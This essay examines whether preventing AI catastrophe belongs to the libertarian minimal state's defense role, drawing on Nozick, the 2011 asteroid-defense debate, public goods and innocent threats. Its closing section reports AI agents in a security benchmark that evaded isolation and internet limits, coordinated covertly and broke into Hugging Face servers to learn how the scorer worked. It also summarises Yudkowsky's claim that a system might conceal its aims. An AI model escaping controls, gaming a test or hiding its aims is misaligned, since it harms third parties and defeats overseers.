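# Existential AI risk as a national-defense function of the minimal state

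## What is the minimal state, and what may it do?

The minimal state, or night-watchman state, protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces their contracts, and does nothing else. The idea belongs to libertarianism, a family of political views that treat individual liberty and private property as the main limits on what governments may do. Libertarians who accept a state at all usually accept only a minimal one, and they count defense against foreign attack among its core tasks.

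Artificial intelligence is a hard case for libertarians. Some researchers and policy writers believe that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people, or everyone. If they are right, a state whose only job is protection seems to have a reason to act. But acting could mean telling private firms what they may not build, and libertarians wanted a minimal state largely to avoid such orders.

### Functions and limits

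The standard modern account comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He defends a state with "the narrow functions of protection against force, theft, fraud, enforcement of contracts" and holds that any larger state violates people's rights. He concludes that the state may not force some citizens to help others or forbid people an activity for their own good. By this standard, the state could ban using a chatbot to shut down a hospital's computers, because the ban protects patients from an attacker, but it could not keep adults away from chatbots for their own good, even if the habit really is bad for them.

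The minimal state is limited to courts, police and a military, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*. Courts settle disputes over property and contracts, police protect people and their belongings at home, and the military guards against attack from abroad. The state does not provide health care, schooling or poor relief. Nozick's one-line definition does not include an army, but it is easily extended to one, because an invading soldier who kills or plunders does what a murderer or burglar does, with a government's backing. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, counts "collective defence against external aggressors" among the night-watchman's tasks in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026). Accounts differ on how the state is funded. In the encyclopedia entry, citizens pay taxes for these services, whereas the philosopher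 Eric Mack, in an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, reads the state as a business that sells protection to its customers.

The minimal state stops at protection because of how Nozick understands rights. He treats them as side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person, whatever goal is being pursued. One could instead treat respect for rights as a goal and try to reduce the total number of violations. Nozick illustrates the difference with a mob, enraged by a crime, that is burning and killing in part of a town. Punishing an innocent man might calm the mob and prevent many murders. Someone who only wanted fewer violations would have to punish him, but side constraints forbid it, because the man's right binds whoever is about to act, even if other people will violate more rights as a result.

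Nozick bases this on the idea that persons are separate. A patient can sensibly put up with the dentist's drill to avoid worse pain later, since the same person benefits. A society has no single life across which to add up gains and losses, and sacrificing one member for the rest, in Nozick's words, "uses him and benefits the others." He argues from this to a ban on aggression, the first use or threat of force against a person or their property, which libertarians call the non-aggression principle. The principle permits defensive force against an aggressor and generally forbids force against anyone else, though there are hard cases involving people who endanger others without having chosen to.

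The reasoning has a gap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out, a utilitarian (someone who judges acts by their total consequences) need not believe in a social super-person. The utilitarian can say that less suffering is better, no matter whose it is. Nozick offers suggestive material against this reply but no compelling case, and he admits in his preface that the book contains no precise theory of the moral basis of rights. Anyone who argues from his premises therefore takes the rights largely as given.

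For AI, though, the structure of the view matters more than its foundation. If a government wants to ban the training of some AI system, someone who accepts side constraints cannot justify the ban merely by showing that it would save lives on balance. He has to show that training the system violates or threatens somebody's rights, so that the ban counts as defense against the developer. Otherwise the ban sacrifices the developer for everyone else's benefit, which Nozick rejects in the case of the mob.

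### How Nozick gets from anarchy to a state

Nozick still has to show that even a state this small can exist without violating rights, so he describes how one could arise where there is no government. People in this condition, which the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke called the state of nature, have rights to life, liberty and possessions and may enforce those rights themselves. But they judge their own cases too kindly, punish too harshly and fall into feuds, and the weak cannot enforce their rights against the strong. So they form protective associations, whose members come to each other's aid. Members tire of always being on call, and some abuse the right to call for help, so entrepreneurs begin selling protection for a fee. When two agencies clash over a dispute between their clients, either one keeps winning and the loser's clients change sides, or each comes to prevail in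 its own district, or the two agree to obey a common court. In all three cases, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system, which Nozick calls the dominant protective association. A few holdouts still enforce their own rights, by methods that may be unreliable. The dominant association forbids them to use such methods on its clients. It then has a monopoly on force but protects only those who pay, an arrangement Nozick calls the ultraminimal state. Under his principle of compensation, part of his wider treatment of risk, the association owes the holdouts compensation for the disadvantage it has imposed on them. The least expensive way to compensate them is to protect them too, which creates a minimal state even though nobody set out to create one.

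Nozick does not claim that any actual state arose like this, and the story cannot by itself justify the governments that now make AI policy. On his account, the state gets all its rights from individuals, who already had them in the state of nature. One can therefore test any proposed AI law by asking whether, if there were no government, a group of neighbors would have the right to stop the developer by force. If they would not, the minimal state does not have that right either.

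A right against attack obliges others to refrain from attacking, but not to come to the rescue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people must acquire a claim to rescue separately, usually by contract. The minimal state's duty to its residents is thus closer to a guard's duty to his clients than to a general duty to look after humanity. If the state ought to protect its residents from AI, that is because it provides them with protection from rights violations. Protecting them from a danger that violated nobody's rights would need a different justification.

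### Minarchists, classical liberals and anarcho-capitalists

Minarchists are libertarians who accept the minimal state and nothing larger, and they consider defense a core function of government. In their view, an AI measure is permissible if, and only if, it is part of protection.

Classical liberals favor small government but allow it some tasks beyond those of the minimal state. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who calls himself a classical liberal, mentions a stable business environment and investment in infrastructure alongside national defense in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, a May 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He regards the state as "a kind of tragic necessity." A classical liberal can support an AI law either as defense or as one of the extra tasks, so that support does not settle whether a minarchist can support the law too.

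Anarcho-capitalists hold that even the minimal state violates rights and that people should buy protection privately. Their best-known theorist is the economist Murray Rothbard, whose conversation with Nozick in the late 1960s prompted Nozick's defense of the state. According to Mack, Rothbard objects that to gain its monopoly, a state must suppress or control rival agencies that have done nothing wrong, and that to fund itself, it must tax, which Rothbard considers theft. Nozick answers the monopoly objection by appealing to risk and compensation, and Mack thinks the taxation objection doesn't apply to a state that funds itself by selling its services. In a chapter that Mises Daily reprinted as *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, Rothbard rejects Nozick's derivation as another variant of the old attempt to justify the state from Lockean premises.

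Rothbard accepts defensive force but objects to the state's monopoly on it. According to Mack, he and Nozick agree that honest agencies may forcibly suppress "outlaw" agencies that sell protection to criminals. An anarcho-capitalist could therefore accept force against someone preparing a catastrophe with AI and still deny that a state should be the one to use that force. But the private market Mack describes develops to deal with freelance thugs and roaming bands. It is much harder to see how competing firms would organize protection against an army or a danger to the whole world.

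### Three routes to an AI catastrophe

The danger comes from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of civilization's permanent collapse, and a catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm short of that. People who worry about these outcomes imagine different ways they could happen, and the differences matter for a state that may use force only for protection.

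The simplest case is misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Ball argues that this danger is no longer hypothetical, because existing AI systems might let attackers cripple hospitals, banks and power plants. He expects biological weapons to become a live problem soon. He reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for harm of this sort. Misuse has a familiar kind of culprit, but that culprit is the user, and the firm that built the system may have meant no harm.

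Loss of control is the case in which an AI system does harm that no person intended and that people cannot stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains this risk in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). Developers do not design an AI system part by part. They write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system behaves as they want, and nobody fully understands what those numbers do. If AI systems became good enough to improve their own successors, the process might eventually produce something far more intelligent than any human. Engineers normally learn from failures, but Yudkowsky argues that a single failure here could kill everyone, and that the system might conceal its aims until it was too late to respond. A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judged the central thesis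 of Yudkowsky's recent book on the subject unproven because it depends on several open questions, and Ball says he is skeptical of existential risk altogether. Yudkowsky's argument does not show that disaster is likely, but it describes a danger that a protective state would have to classify somehow.

Of the existential risks from AI, a hostile state's use of the technology is closest to the threats armies have always dealt with. Writers at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, argue that the United States must go beyond checking the safety of private products and use frontier AI to evaluate and counter what its most dangerous enemies could do with AI. Few minarchists would object in principle, because the government would be studying and repelling an enemy. The proposal leaves open whether the government may also restrict firms at home.

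### The claim and what it has to establish

The claim under examination is that preventing an AI catastrophe, whatever its cause, is part of the minimal state's ordinary protective function. Ball comes close to stating it. He gives four reasons for regulating catastrophic risks, one of which is that national defense is "a key pillar of why we have a state." The others are that such disasters are very bad, that firms have weak incentives to prevent damage that falls mostly on outsiders, and that national-security officials will step in anyway. Only the defense argument is directly relevant to a minarchist. Ball applies it only to misuse, and he opposes pauses and bans on AI development, so his version is much narrower than the full claim.

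Yudkowsky, who grew up on libertarian writing and still feels its pull, goes much further and wants an international halt to the race toward superhuman AI, backed by military force if necessary. His argument depends on how far a product's harm extends. If a product endangers only customers who know what they are buying, it is a matter between them and the seller. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can try out different laws. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, governments have to deal with it by treaty. A minarchist will like the starting point but will also ask whether exposing people to the harm violates their rights. The answer determines whether anyone may use force at all, while the reach of the harm helps decide which government should handle it.

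Someone could instead grant that restrictions violate developers' rights and say that rights yield in emergencies, a possibility Nozick leaves open in a footnote about "catastrophic moral horror." Libertarians would be far more comfortable with the claim that the restrictions are part of the state's ordinary protective role, if it held. Michael Huemer's *The Case for Tyranny* (2020) presents existential risk as an argument against liberty that is hard to answer and that favors "a pretty intrusive state." If protecting against such risks was always the night-watchman state's job, a libertarian can meet at least part of that challenge without giving up any principle.

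The argument must first show that AI catastrophe is the kind of threat the minimal state exists to repel. An attack by a foreign government using AI clearly is, but it is far from clear that unintended deaths caused by a machine are. The argument must then settle whether the state may act before harm occurs. Courts normally punish or award damages afterward, but an extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Even if the state may act early, there is still the question of which measures it may use. It might be allowed to forbid or limit what AI developers build, train or release, or it might be allowed only defensive measures, such as hardening a hospital's computers against attack, which make a disaster less harmful without restricting developers.

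## Does defense cover threats that no one is making?

Any libertarian who accepts a state will let it fight an invading army, because the invaders are violating people's rights. An asteroid has no intentions and violates no rights, so whether the minimal state may protect people from one depends on what its protective function is for. Several law professors and economists argued about this question on their blogs in February 2011.

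The debate began with The Volokh Conspiracy's *Asteroid defense and libertarianism*, a post of a few paragraphs by the law professor Alexander (Sasha) Volokh. He agreed with a fellow blogger that the US Constitution lets Congress spend tax money to protect the Earth from an asteroid. What he doubted was that Congress would be morally entitled to do it. Laid out as premises, his reasoning is:

1. Taxing people infringes their rights.
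2. A government may infringe people's rights only if it thereby protects people's rights to a greater extent.
3. An asteroid that hits the Earth violates nobody's rights.
4. Therefore, a government may not tax people to stop an asteroid.

The requirement of greater protection allows Volokh to accept a government at all. He thinks police, courts and the military meet it, presumably because taxation does less damage to rights than the crimes and invasions they prevent. He compares death by asteroid to death by lightning or a falling tree, where nobody has wronged the victim, so preventing it would not count as protecting rights. He is cautious about this step, saying it is "not obvious" that an asteroid violates anyone's rights. If it does not, he isn't sure he can justify the tax.

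Volokh is more permissive than Nozick because he weighs rights violations against one another, which Nozick rejects in his case of the mob and the innocent man. Someone who accepts strict side constraints would object to the asteroid-defense tax whether or not an asteroid strike violates anyone's rights.

Volokh allows one exception. If news of the asteroid would set off looting and other lawlessness, the government could tax people to stop the asteroid because that would prevent those crimes. The exception does not apply if the public doesn't know about the asteroid. Oddly, under this rule the government would have less authority to save a calm, law-abiding population than one that would turn to crime on hearing the news.

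Another difficulty with counting violations is that extinction would end theft and murder. A government that only wanted fewer rights violations would therefore have no reason to prevent a sudden extinction, and might even have a reason to welcome it. Volokh writes about protecting people's rights, presumably those of living people. But then it is hard to see why keeping them alive isn't part of the government's job.

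The economist Bryan Caplan once used the asteroid example to argue that Volokh's view leads to an absurd conclusion. Volokh answered that this kind of argument doesn't work against someone "who's willing to be absurd," and that he might accept the conclusion. He also admitted that it made him uncomfortable, as does his belief that patents are very useful but morally unjustifiable, and he said he was open to persuasion.

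### The replies

TaxProf Blog, a blog for tax-law professors, listed nine posts that followed, four of them by the economist Brad DeLong. The title of DeLong's first post called America's libertarians "completely insane." He took Volokh to believe that the government may not tax people to install lightning rods or trim trees along public roads, and that it would be immoral to warn people of an approaching asteroid because the warning would cause looting. Volokh's own examples do suggest the view about lightning rods. Whether he would say the same of the trees is less clear, since a tree on a public road has an owner who may be responsible when it falls. DeLong misread him on warnings. Volokh never claimed that warning people was wrong, only that the prospect of looting could justify an otherwise unjustified tax.

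On the academic blog Crooked Timber, John Q (2011), in *The Onion meets Poe’s Law*, predicted that libertarians would soon deny that asteroids exist, since they dismiss any physical fact that would require the government to act. This does not answer Volokh, who accepted both the physical facts and the unwelcome conclusion. Some of the comments were better. Chris Bertram pointed out that Volokh, in the comments on his own post, had also classed starvation as a natural cause of death, which a government may prevent only for indirect reasons such as cheaper law enforcement. Another commenter joked that academics should declare asteroids to be inhabited by spirits who hate freedom, so that the government could defend the Earth with a clear conscience. This points to a serious objection. The rock and the deaths would be the same either way, so it is odd for the government's right to act to depend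 on whether there is a mind behind the danger. A third commenter explained why libertarians might still oppose tax-funded asteroid defense. If people may be taxed for it because everyone ends up better off, the same reasoning applies to disease, food safety and poverty.

Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor who blogged alongside Volokh, replied with a post called *Libertarianism and Asteroid Defense*, and protested in the title of another that DeLong had misrepresented his position. The general view he has defended since then easily allows for stopping asteroids. The law professor Andrew Koppelman, a critic of libertarianism, quotes him as arguing that the usual failures of democratic government "should create a presumption against state control," though Koppelman (2022) writes in *Somin on Koppelman on Somin on Koppelman* that Somin does not dispute that large regulatory programs are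 sometimes justified. An approaching asteroid that nobody else is going to stop would be very good evidence for overcoming that presumption. But this argument is about what governments and markets do well, so it does not settle whether stopping an asteroid belongs to the protective function.

Much depends on the kind of libertarian one is. In Cato Unbound's *Plausible Libertarianism* (2013), Caplan separates rights-based libertarians, who hold that violating someone's rights is impermissible and not merely bad, from consequentialists, who judge by results. *A Note on the Libertarian Asteroid Dilemma* (2011), a blog post by a critic of libertarianism, applies a similar distinction to the asteroid. Someone who defends a limited state on utilitarian grounds can endorse the tax, while an anarcho-capitalist who believes in natural rights would have to condemn it even if it were humanity's last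 hope. The post also argues that the case can't be dismissed as far-fetched, because ethical theories have to handle possible cases and large asteroids do occasionally hit the Earth.

The fullest defense of Volokh came from Robert Murphy, an economist who follows Rothbard and thinks even taxes for police are theft. In the Mises Institute's *Empirical Evidence That Brad DeLong Is Completely Obtuse*, Murphy disagrees with Volokh about weighing violations but finds the rest of his reasoning sound. He compares the asteroid tax to murdering a healthy man so that surgeons can use his organs to save three patients from dying of natural causes, and argues that one likewise may not steal to prevent deaths from a natural disaster. Murphy then asks what DeLong would do if Martians threatened to blow up the Earth unless humans tortured a thousand infants to death. If DeLong would hesitate, Murphy argues,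 he too believes there are things one may not do even to save the world.

Murphy's Martian example shows that a limit of this sort isn't insane, but the comparison with organ theft is weaker. A tax bill is a much smaller wrong than a killing, and many people who believe in rights think that small infringements are easier to justify than large ones. The man who loses his organs also gets nothing in return, whereas the taxpayer would have died with everyone else without the tax. Nozick's complaint about sacrificing one person for the rest therefore hardly applies to the taxpayer. The taxpayer still has not consented, and Nozick does not let the state force people to do things for their own good, so the objection survives, but in a much milder form than Murphy gives it.

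Other absolutists have found their position hard to keep. In *Block's Epicycle*, Caplan describes how the anarcho-capitalist Walter Block considered Martians who would blow up the Earth if people adopted certain libertarian policies. Block was unwilling to recommend the Earth's destruction, so he recast libertarianism as a theory of punishment for those who break the non-aggression principle. In Murphy's account, the economist David Friedman, also an anarcho-capitalist, grants that the tax would violate rights and hopes that people would violate them anyway. Both positions allow the planet to be saved, but they treat the rescue as a wrong committed for a good reason, not as part of a state's ordinary work.

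### Two readings of the protective function

The state's purpose can be read as preventing violations of rights (the rights reading) or as protecting people from destruction, whatever the cause (the survival reading). *The Poverty of Natural Rights Libertarianism*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, gives reasoning similar to Nozick's for the rights reading. Officials who use force to protect rights act for individuals defending themselves, and officials who use force for anything else violate rights. The usual idea of national defense also fits this reading. The chapter *National Goods Versus Public Goods* describes defense as protection from aggressors outside the state's jurisdiction, usually foreign states.

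The survival reading is closer to how many libertarians talk in emergencies. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, *Libertarianism and the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2020), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that libertarians do not want a government "dysfunctionally paralyzed in the face of a massive threat to people’s lives." The same sentence also mentions protecting individual rights. Protecting lives and protecting rights are easy to confuse because they lead to the same policy in the most familiar cases.

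The rights reading and the survival reading both let the state fight an invading army, because its soldiers kill people and take their property. The two readings differ if a foreign navy seizes an uninhabited island from its owner without hurting anyone. The rights reading would let the state take the island back, while the survival reading would give it no reason to. The survival reading therefore works best as an addition to the rights reading, and the question is whether a minarchist may add it.

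The readings differ on the asteroid. Under the rights reading, anyone may destroy it, because it has no rights, but no one may be forced to pay for the effort. People in the path of a failed deflection might also have a complaint. The libertarian magazine Reason reports a worry of Russell Schweickart, a former Apollo astronaut, that as an asteroid was deflected, its predicted point of impact would move across borders until it left the planet. If the operation failed halfway, an asteroid that had been going to hit Europe might hit China. Protecting one group from a natural danger can thus expose another to a man-made one, which puts the second group's rights at stake.

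A natural pandemic is a mixed case for the rights reading. The virus is like the asteroid, but people spread it, and early estimates reported by the Hoover Institution suggested that each person with COVID-19 would infect between two and three others. Someone who knows he is contagious and walks into a crowded room endangers the people there, so a rights-based state might well keep him out. It could not tax everyone to develop a vaccine on the same grounds, unless the vaccine counted as protection against carriers. Most carriers don't know they are infected, which makes them innocent threats, people who endanger others without choosing to. The survival reading avoids these difficulties because it lets the state both isolate the sick and pay for the vaccine.

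Libertarians divided over COVID-19. Merion West, an online magazine, claims that most of them accept the need for some central authority over public health, though not necessarily the state. An overview hosted by the Cato Institute describes libertarians ranging from those who accommodated strong government action to those who rejected it. The most accommodating stressed that the measures were necessary and the circumstances extraordinary. The columnist Megan McArdle called for the government to "subsidize everything," which she admitted were hard words for a libertarian. She was making an exception to her principles, but a defender of the survival reading would have to say that none was needed.

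The rights reading gives a different answer if somebody engineers a virus and releases it on purpose. That person is as much an aggressor as an invading soldier, so the state may stop him. It may also pay for vaccines, because the right to stop an attacker includes the right to block his attack. So the state may fund a vaccine against a disease that came from a terrorist's laboratory but not against the identical disease if it came from a bat. A defender of the rights reading can accept that, since it follows from the distinction between murder and misfortune. A harder, practical problem is that nobody may know at the start of an outbreak where the virus came from, and by the time investigators find out, the vaccine may be too late. The state could act on the chance that the outbreak was an attack, but if a small chance is enough, it could act against nearly every new disease, and the distinction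 would no longer limit it much.

The survival reading has the opposite weakness of being hard to limit. Heart disease and hunger also kill people. If the cause of death is irrelevant, a state that may tax people to stop an asteroid seems also permitted to tax them for hospitals and food, and then it is no longer minimal. Confining the reading to dangers that threaten a whole society at once would set a usable limit, but it needs a reason why a death counts for more when many others happen on the same day. A better reason for the limit might be that individuals can buy food and see a doctor but cannot protect themselves from an asteroid. This is roughly the argument for public goods, which covers much more than defense.

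One can also keep the rights reading and still save people. In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1978), the philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a backpacker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. Most people think that the backpacker may do this and that he owes the owner compensation afterward. A tax for asteroid defense could work the same way, and the taxpayer might be easy to compensate, since the defense would save his life. But the backpacker has infringed the owner's rights and is excused because of the blizzard. The tax would likewise rest on an emergency exception, which the claim about ordinary protection was supposed to avoid.

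I think the rights reading fits Nozick's definition of the minimal state, because force, theft and fraud are things that people do. A minarchist who wants the state to defend against asteroids therefore has to change the definition, find an aggressor or admit an exception. Whether the same applies to an AI catastrophe depends largely on whether the catastrophe would be something that somebody does.

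### Who has to pay?

Volokh's argument applies only if people must be taxed. A state funded by voluntary payments could buy an interceptor without infringing anybody's rights, but this kind of protection is unusually hard to sell.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1967), in *Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency*, call defense a classic example of a public good. Economists mean that one person's protection does not use up anyone else's, and that the provider cannot easily exclude those who don't pay. A missile shield over a city protects the household that contributed and the household next door that didn't. Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Defense* explains that each person therefore has an incentive to wait for others to provide it. If enough people wait, the city has no shield even though everyone would gladly have paid for one. This free-rider problem is the main economic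 argument for compulsory funding.

The free-rider argument for a tax-funded army applies at least as well to asteroid defense. Marginal Revolution's *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009) explains that an economics textbook uses asteroids as its example because deflecting one benefits all of humanity, so whole countries can free-ride. At the time, according to the post, neither markets nor governments provided asteroid deflection. In 2022 NASA used taxpayers' money to deliberately crash a spacecraft into a small asteroid, which changed its orbit. The Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, points out that a single successful interception protects the whole world, whereas cutting greenhouse gases depends on everyone's combined effort. One rich country with a great deal to lose may therefore find it worthwhile to deflect an asteroid alone. That eases free-riding between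 countries, but not among the citizens of the country that acts.

A minarchist who justifies taxes for the army because defense is a public good has no obvious way to exclude asteroid defense, or many other public goods. Miller (2013), in *Tyler Cowen on Government and Public Goods*, reports that the libertarian economist Tyler Cowen wants the government to provide more of them, including pandemic preparation and rewards for medical research. A classical liberal can agree with Cowen. A minarchist who wants to fund armies but not these other goods needs a reason besides free-riding, and the obvious one is that armies fight aggressors.

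Some economists deny that armies are public goods. In *A Simple Proof that "National Defense" is Not a Public Good*, Caplan adds up what people in every country would pay for their security. His critical assumption is that on average people will pay more to be safe themselves than to make others less safe. Since an army that protects its own country can also threaten others, its benefits to the world may be smaller than its costs. This argument hardly applies to asteroid defense, because an interceptor is not normally a threat to anyone, so on Caplan's accounting asteroid defense is a clearer public good than national defense. The current edition of the Econlib entry makes the more modest point that spending labeled "defense" need not protect anybody and may even provoke enemies.

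Even if the public-goods argument is right that people would benefit from paying, a libertarian will still ask why that permits anyone to make them pay. One answer is the principle of fairness, which the philosophers H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls defended. It holds that if others follow the rules of a cooperative scheme and bear its burdens, those who enjoy the benefits owe their share. Nozick objects with an example. Some neighbors find a public-address system and assign each of the neighborhood's 365 adults a day to play records and tell stories on it. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed listening. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up your day when it comes, and that the neighbors certainly may not force you to. He reasons that you never agreed to the scheme, and that people cannot create a debt by giving you something you didn't ask for.

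The story is persuasive partly because the benefit is so slight. Someone could reasonably prefer a free day to a year of amateur radio, but very few people would rather die than pay a modest tax. The political theorist George Klosko has argued that practically everyone needs certain goods, including defense, whatever else they want, and that these goods can create obligations even for people who never asked for them. This is a serious reply, and it applies well to an asteroid. But it creates a problem for the minarchist, because the obligation depends on how badly people need the good, regardless of whether a criminal or an asteroid threatens them.

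Nozick's account of how a state might arise does not justify forcing people to pay for defense. The dominant association may restrain holdouts only because their methods of enforcing their rights endanger its clients, and someone who merely declines to pay for the army endangers nobody.

The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand proposed funding a minimal state without taxes. *Government Financing in a Free Society* (1964) suggests that people could pay the government a fee to make their contracts enforceable in court, or refuse and rely on the other party's honor. It also mentions a government lottery. The fee is a clever idea because a court can turn away people who haven't paid, while an army can't, so the government could fund the army by selling contract enforcement. But the fee would have to cover the army as well as the courts, and a private arbitrator with no army to maintain could offer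 the same enforcement for less. To keep the revenue, the government would have to shut out the arbitrators, and a fee that people can escape only by doing without enforceable contracts begins to look like a tax.

Murphy thinks the market could pay for an interceptor directly. People would pledge, say, $100 each to whichever company averted the disaster, and a list of astronomers and physicists would vote on whether it had succeeded. Organizers would publish the names of those who pledged so that others could shame the rest. He finds it hard to imagine fewer than 100 million people signing, which would make a prize of $10 billion. Investors would then decide which companies to back. *Funding Public Goods*, from C4SS, a think tank that advocates a stateless society, recommends similar devices, including social pressure and the philosopher David Schmidtz's money-back guarantee, which refunds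 contributors if too few others join. The guarantee removes the fear of paying into a project that collapses, but people may still be tempted to let others pay for one that is going to succeed anyway.

Murphy's figures are guesses, and they assume a threat that is known and imminent. As a commenter at Crooked Timber pointed out, there is little anyone can do about an asteroid without many years of warning, so the first task is to find the dangerous ones. That means raising the money long before anyone knows the date of an impact, when most people have more pressing worries. Voluntary pledges are least likely to pay for public goods that prevent remote or uncertain disasters.

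David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which defends anarcho-capitalism, has a chapter titled "National Defense: The Hard Problem." According to a review on Econlib, he argues there that anarchists, himself included, do not yet have a good solution. Voluntary defense against a foreign state may be possible, but he does not claim that it always will be. If it proved impossible, he would not try to abolish the last remnant of government, since he would rather pay taxes to Washington than to Moscow. In *My Response to David Osterfeld*, he mentions a later chapter, in the book's third edition, about how a stateless society might defend itself.

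His concession is about an army, which every minarchist wants. Taxes for an army are hard to reconcile with strict rights, but most minarchists accept them, and those who do may find it petty to refuse a smaller tax to stop an asteroid. However, the public-goods argument only supports making people contribute to something. It gives no reason to forbid a person to build a machine on his own land with his own money.

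## Is an AI catastrophe an attack, an accident or a natural disaster?

A rights-based state may forbid someone to build a machine only if building it violates or threatens other people's rights. Unlike Volokh's asteroid, an AI system always has people behind it, who train, own and run it. Whether any of them wrongs anyone depends on how the catastrophe happens.

### Harm that somebody intends

A government that uses AI to shut down another country's power grid in winter violates the rights of the people who freeze, just as it would if it bombed the power stations. A terrorist who releases an engineered virus is just as clearly an aggressor, whether or not an AI system helped him design it.

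The developer's responsibility is harder to settle. Libertarians normally blame the man who kills with a knife and not the shop that sold it, unless the shopkeeper knew what the customer was planning. But an AI developer might know that a few of its millions of customers want to kill people, and that its system would help them far more than a knife would, without knowing which customers they are. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a free-market response to Ball, says the hard question is "where the risk attaches" and whether a proposed rule targets that point. For a minarchist, it attaches first to the attacker. The state may arrest him, cut off his access and protect his targets without accusing the developer of anything. To justify restricting what the developer may build or sell, a minarchist must also hold that putting such a tool within the attacker's reach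 already wrongs his eventual victims.

### Harm that nobody intends

In a loss-of-control catastrophe, no person orders the killing. The possible attackers are then the developer and the AI itself, and Nozick's discussion of innocent threats is relevant to both.

Nozick imagines that you are at the bottom of a deep well when someone throws a third person down at you. The falling man will survive by landing on you, but you will die unless you disintegrate him with your ray gun. Nozick calls him an innocent threat because he has done nothing wrong, whereas he would be an aggressor if he had jumped on purpose. Nozick says that a ban on aggression "does not prohibit the use of force in defense" against an innocent threat, though the man deserves no punishment. He doesn't settle how much force is allowed, saying only that "different principles must apply." He also wonders whether the falling man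 may shoot back, and concedes that anyone who makes nonaggression central must eventually answer such questions.

An AI system fits Nozick's case of the falling man only loosely, because he was writing about persons and an AI system may be only a thing. If it is a thing, force against it is easier to justify. In the same chapter, Nozick writes that there is no side constraint on how people may use a tool, apart from the constraints on using it upon others. If you may shoot a falling man to save yourself, you may certainly destroy a falling object, whoever owns it. By the same reasoning, a group of neighbors could cut the power to a machine that was about to kill them, even if its owner objected. A minimal state that gets its rights from them could do the same without an emergency exception.

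This permission covers only force against a machine that has already become a threat, and Yudkowsky fears that a very capable system would conceal its aims until it was too late to respond. Force could also harm what Nozick calls innocent shields, such as people strapped to the front of an aggressor's tank so that it can't be hit without hitting them. If hospitals had come to depend on the dangerous system, shutting it down could kill patients, who would be in much the same position. As with the asteroid, the right to use force doesn't include a right to tax other people to pay for the weapon.

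Nozick's definition of an innocent threat fits the developer better than the machine. It describes someone who "innocently is a causal agent in a process" and would be an aggressor if he had chosen that role. Suppose a careful, well-meaning firm is about to switch on a system that, unknown to the firm, will kill everyone. If its engineers knew and went ahead, they would be mass murderers. Since they don't know, they are innocent threats, and the people they are about to kill may use force to stop them. Nobody would have to prove bad intent or even carelessness first, but somebody would have to establish that the developer really is a threat. In Nozick's example, the man in the well is already falling, whereas experts disagree about whether advanced AI will kill anybody. The example doesn't settle whether force is justified against a threat that is only possible.

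A developer who understands the danger and goes ahead anyway is recklessly imposing risk on others, like someone who practices archery beside a playground, knowing he might hit a child but not wanting to. If an arrow hits a child, the archer has violated the child's rights, though he is not a murderer. The dispute is about whether the neighbors may take away his bow beforehand. Rabinowitz's doctoral thesis on Nozick, *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* (1978), calls conduct of this general kind a "non-aggressive risky act" and argues that Nozick's account of when force may prevent it is "radically mistaken."

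Which description suits AI developers depends partly on what they know. They can't plead ignorance as easily as most carriers of COVID-19 could, since leaders of AI companies called for a collective slowdown in September 2026 (Grossman 2026, *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*). Someone who warns the public about his own industry and keeps building has at least noticed the risk. He may still believe that his own work is safe, which would make him less guilty. Guilt matters a great deal for punishment but much less for whether others may defend themselves, because they may do that even against the innocent.

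Either way, a loss-of-control catastrophe would be an accident that people helped cause, unlike a natural disaster such as an asteroid strike. On the rights reading, the state's authority to prevent it would come from those people's part in causing it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

A small accident of this kind happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI systems broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI system can find and exploit security flaws. The systems ran as agents, each working through many steps by itself with access to software tools. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet, but they got around both restrictions and used an internal software service as a message board.

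Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, with help from the research group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

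OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed." The cause was mundane. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents broke in mainly to learn how a test's scorer worked. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the board were among those 198. Agents had found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but in their messages they treated those answers as worthless, because the published description of the test said that the scorer would also check how an agent had got its answer. OpenAI's own version of the test didn't include that check, so the break-in gained the agents nothing.

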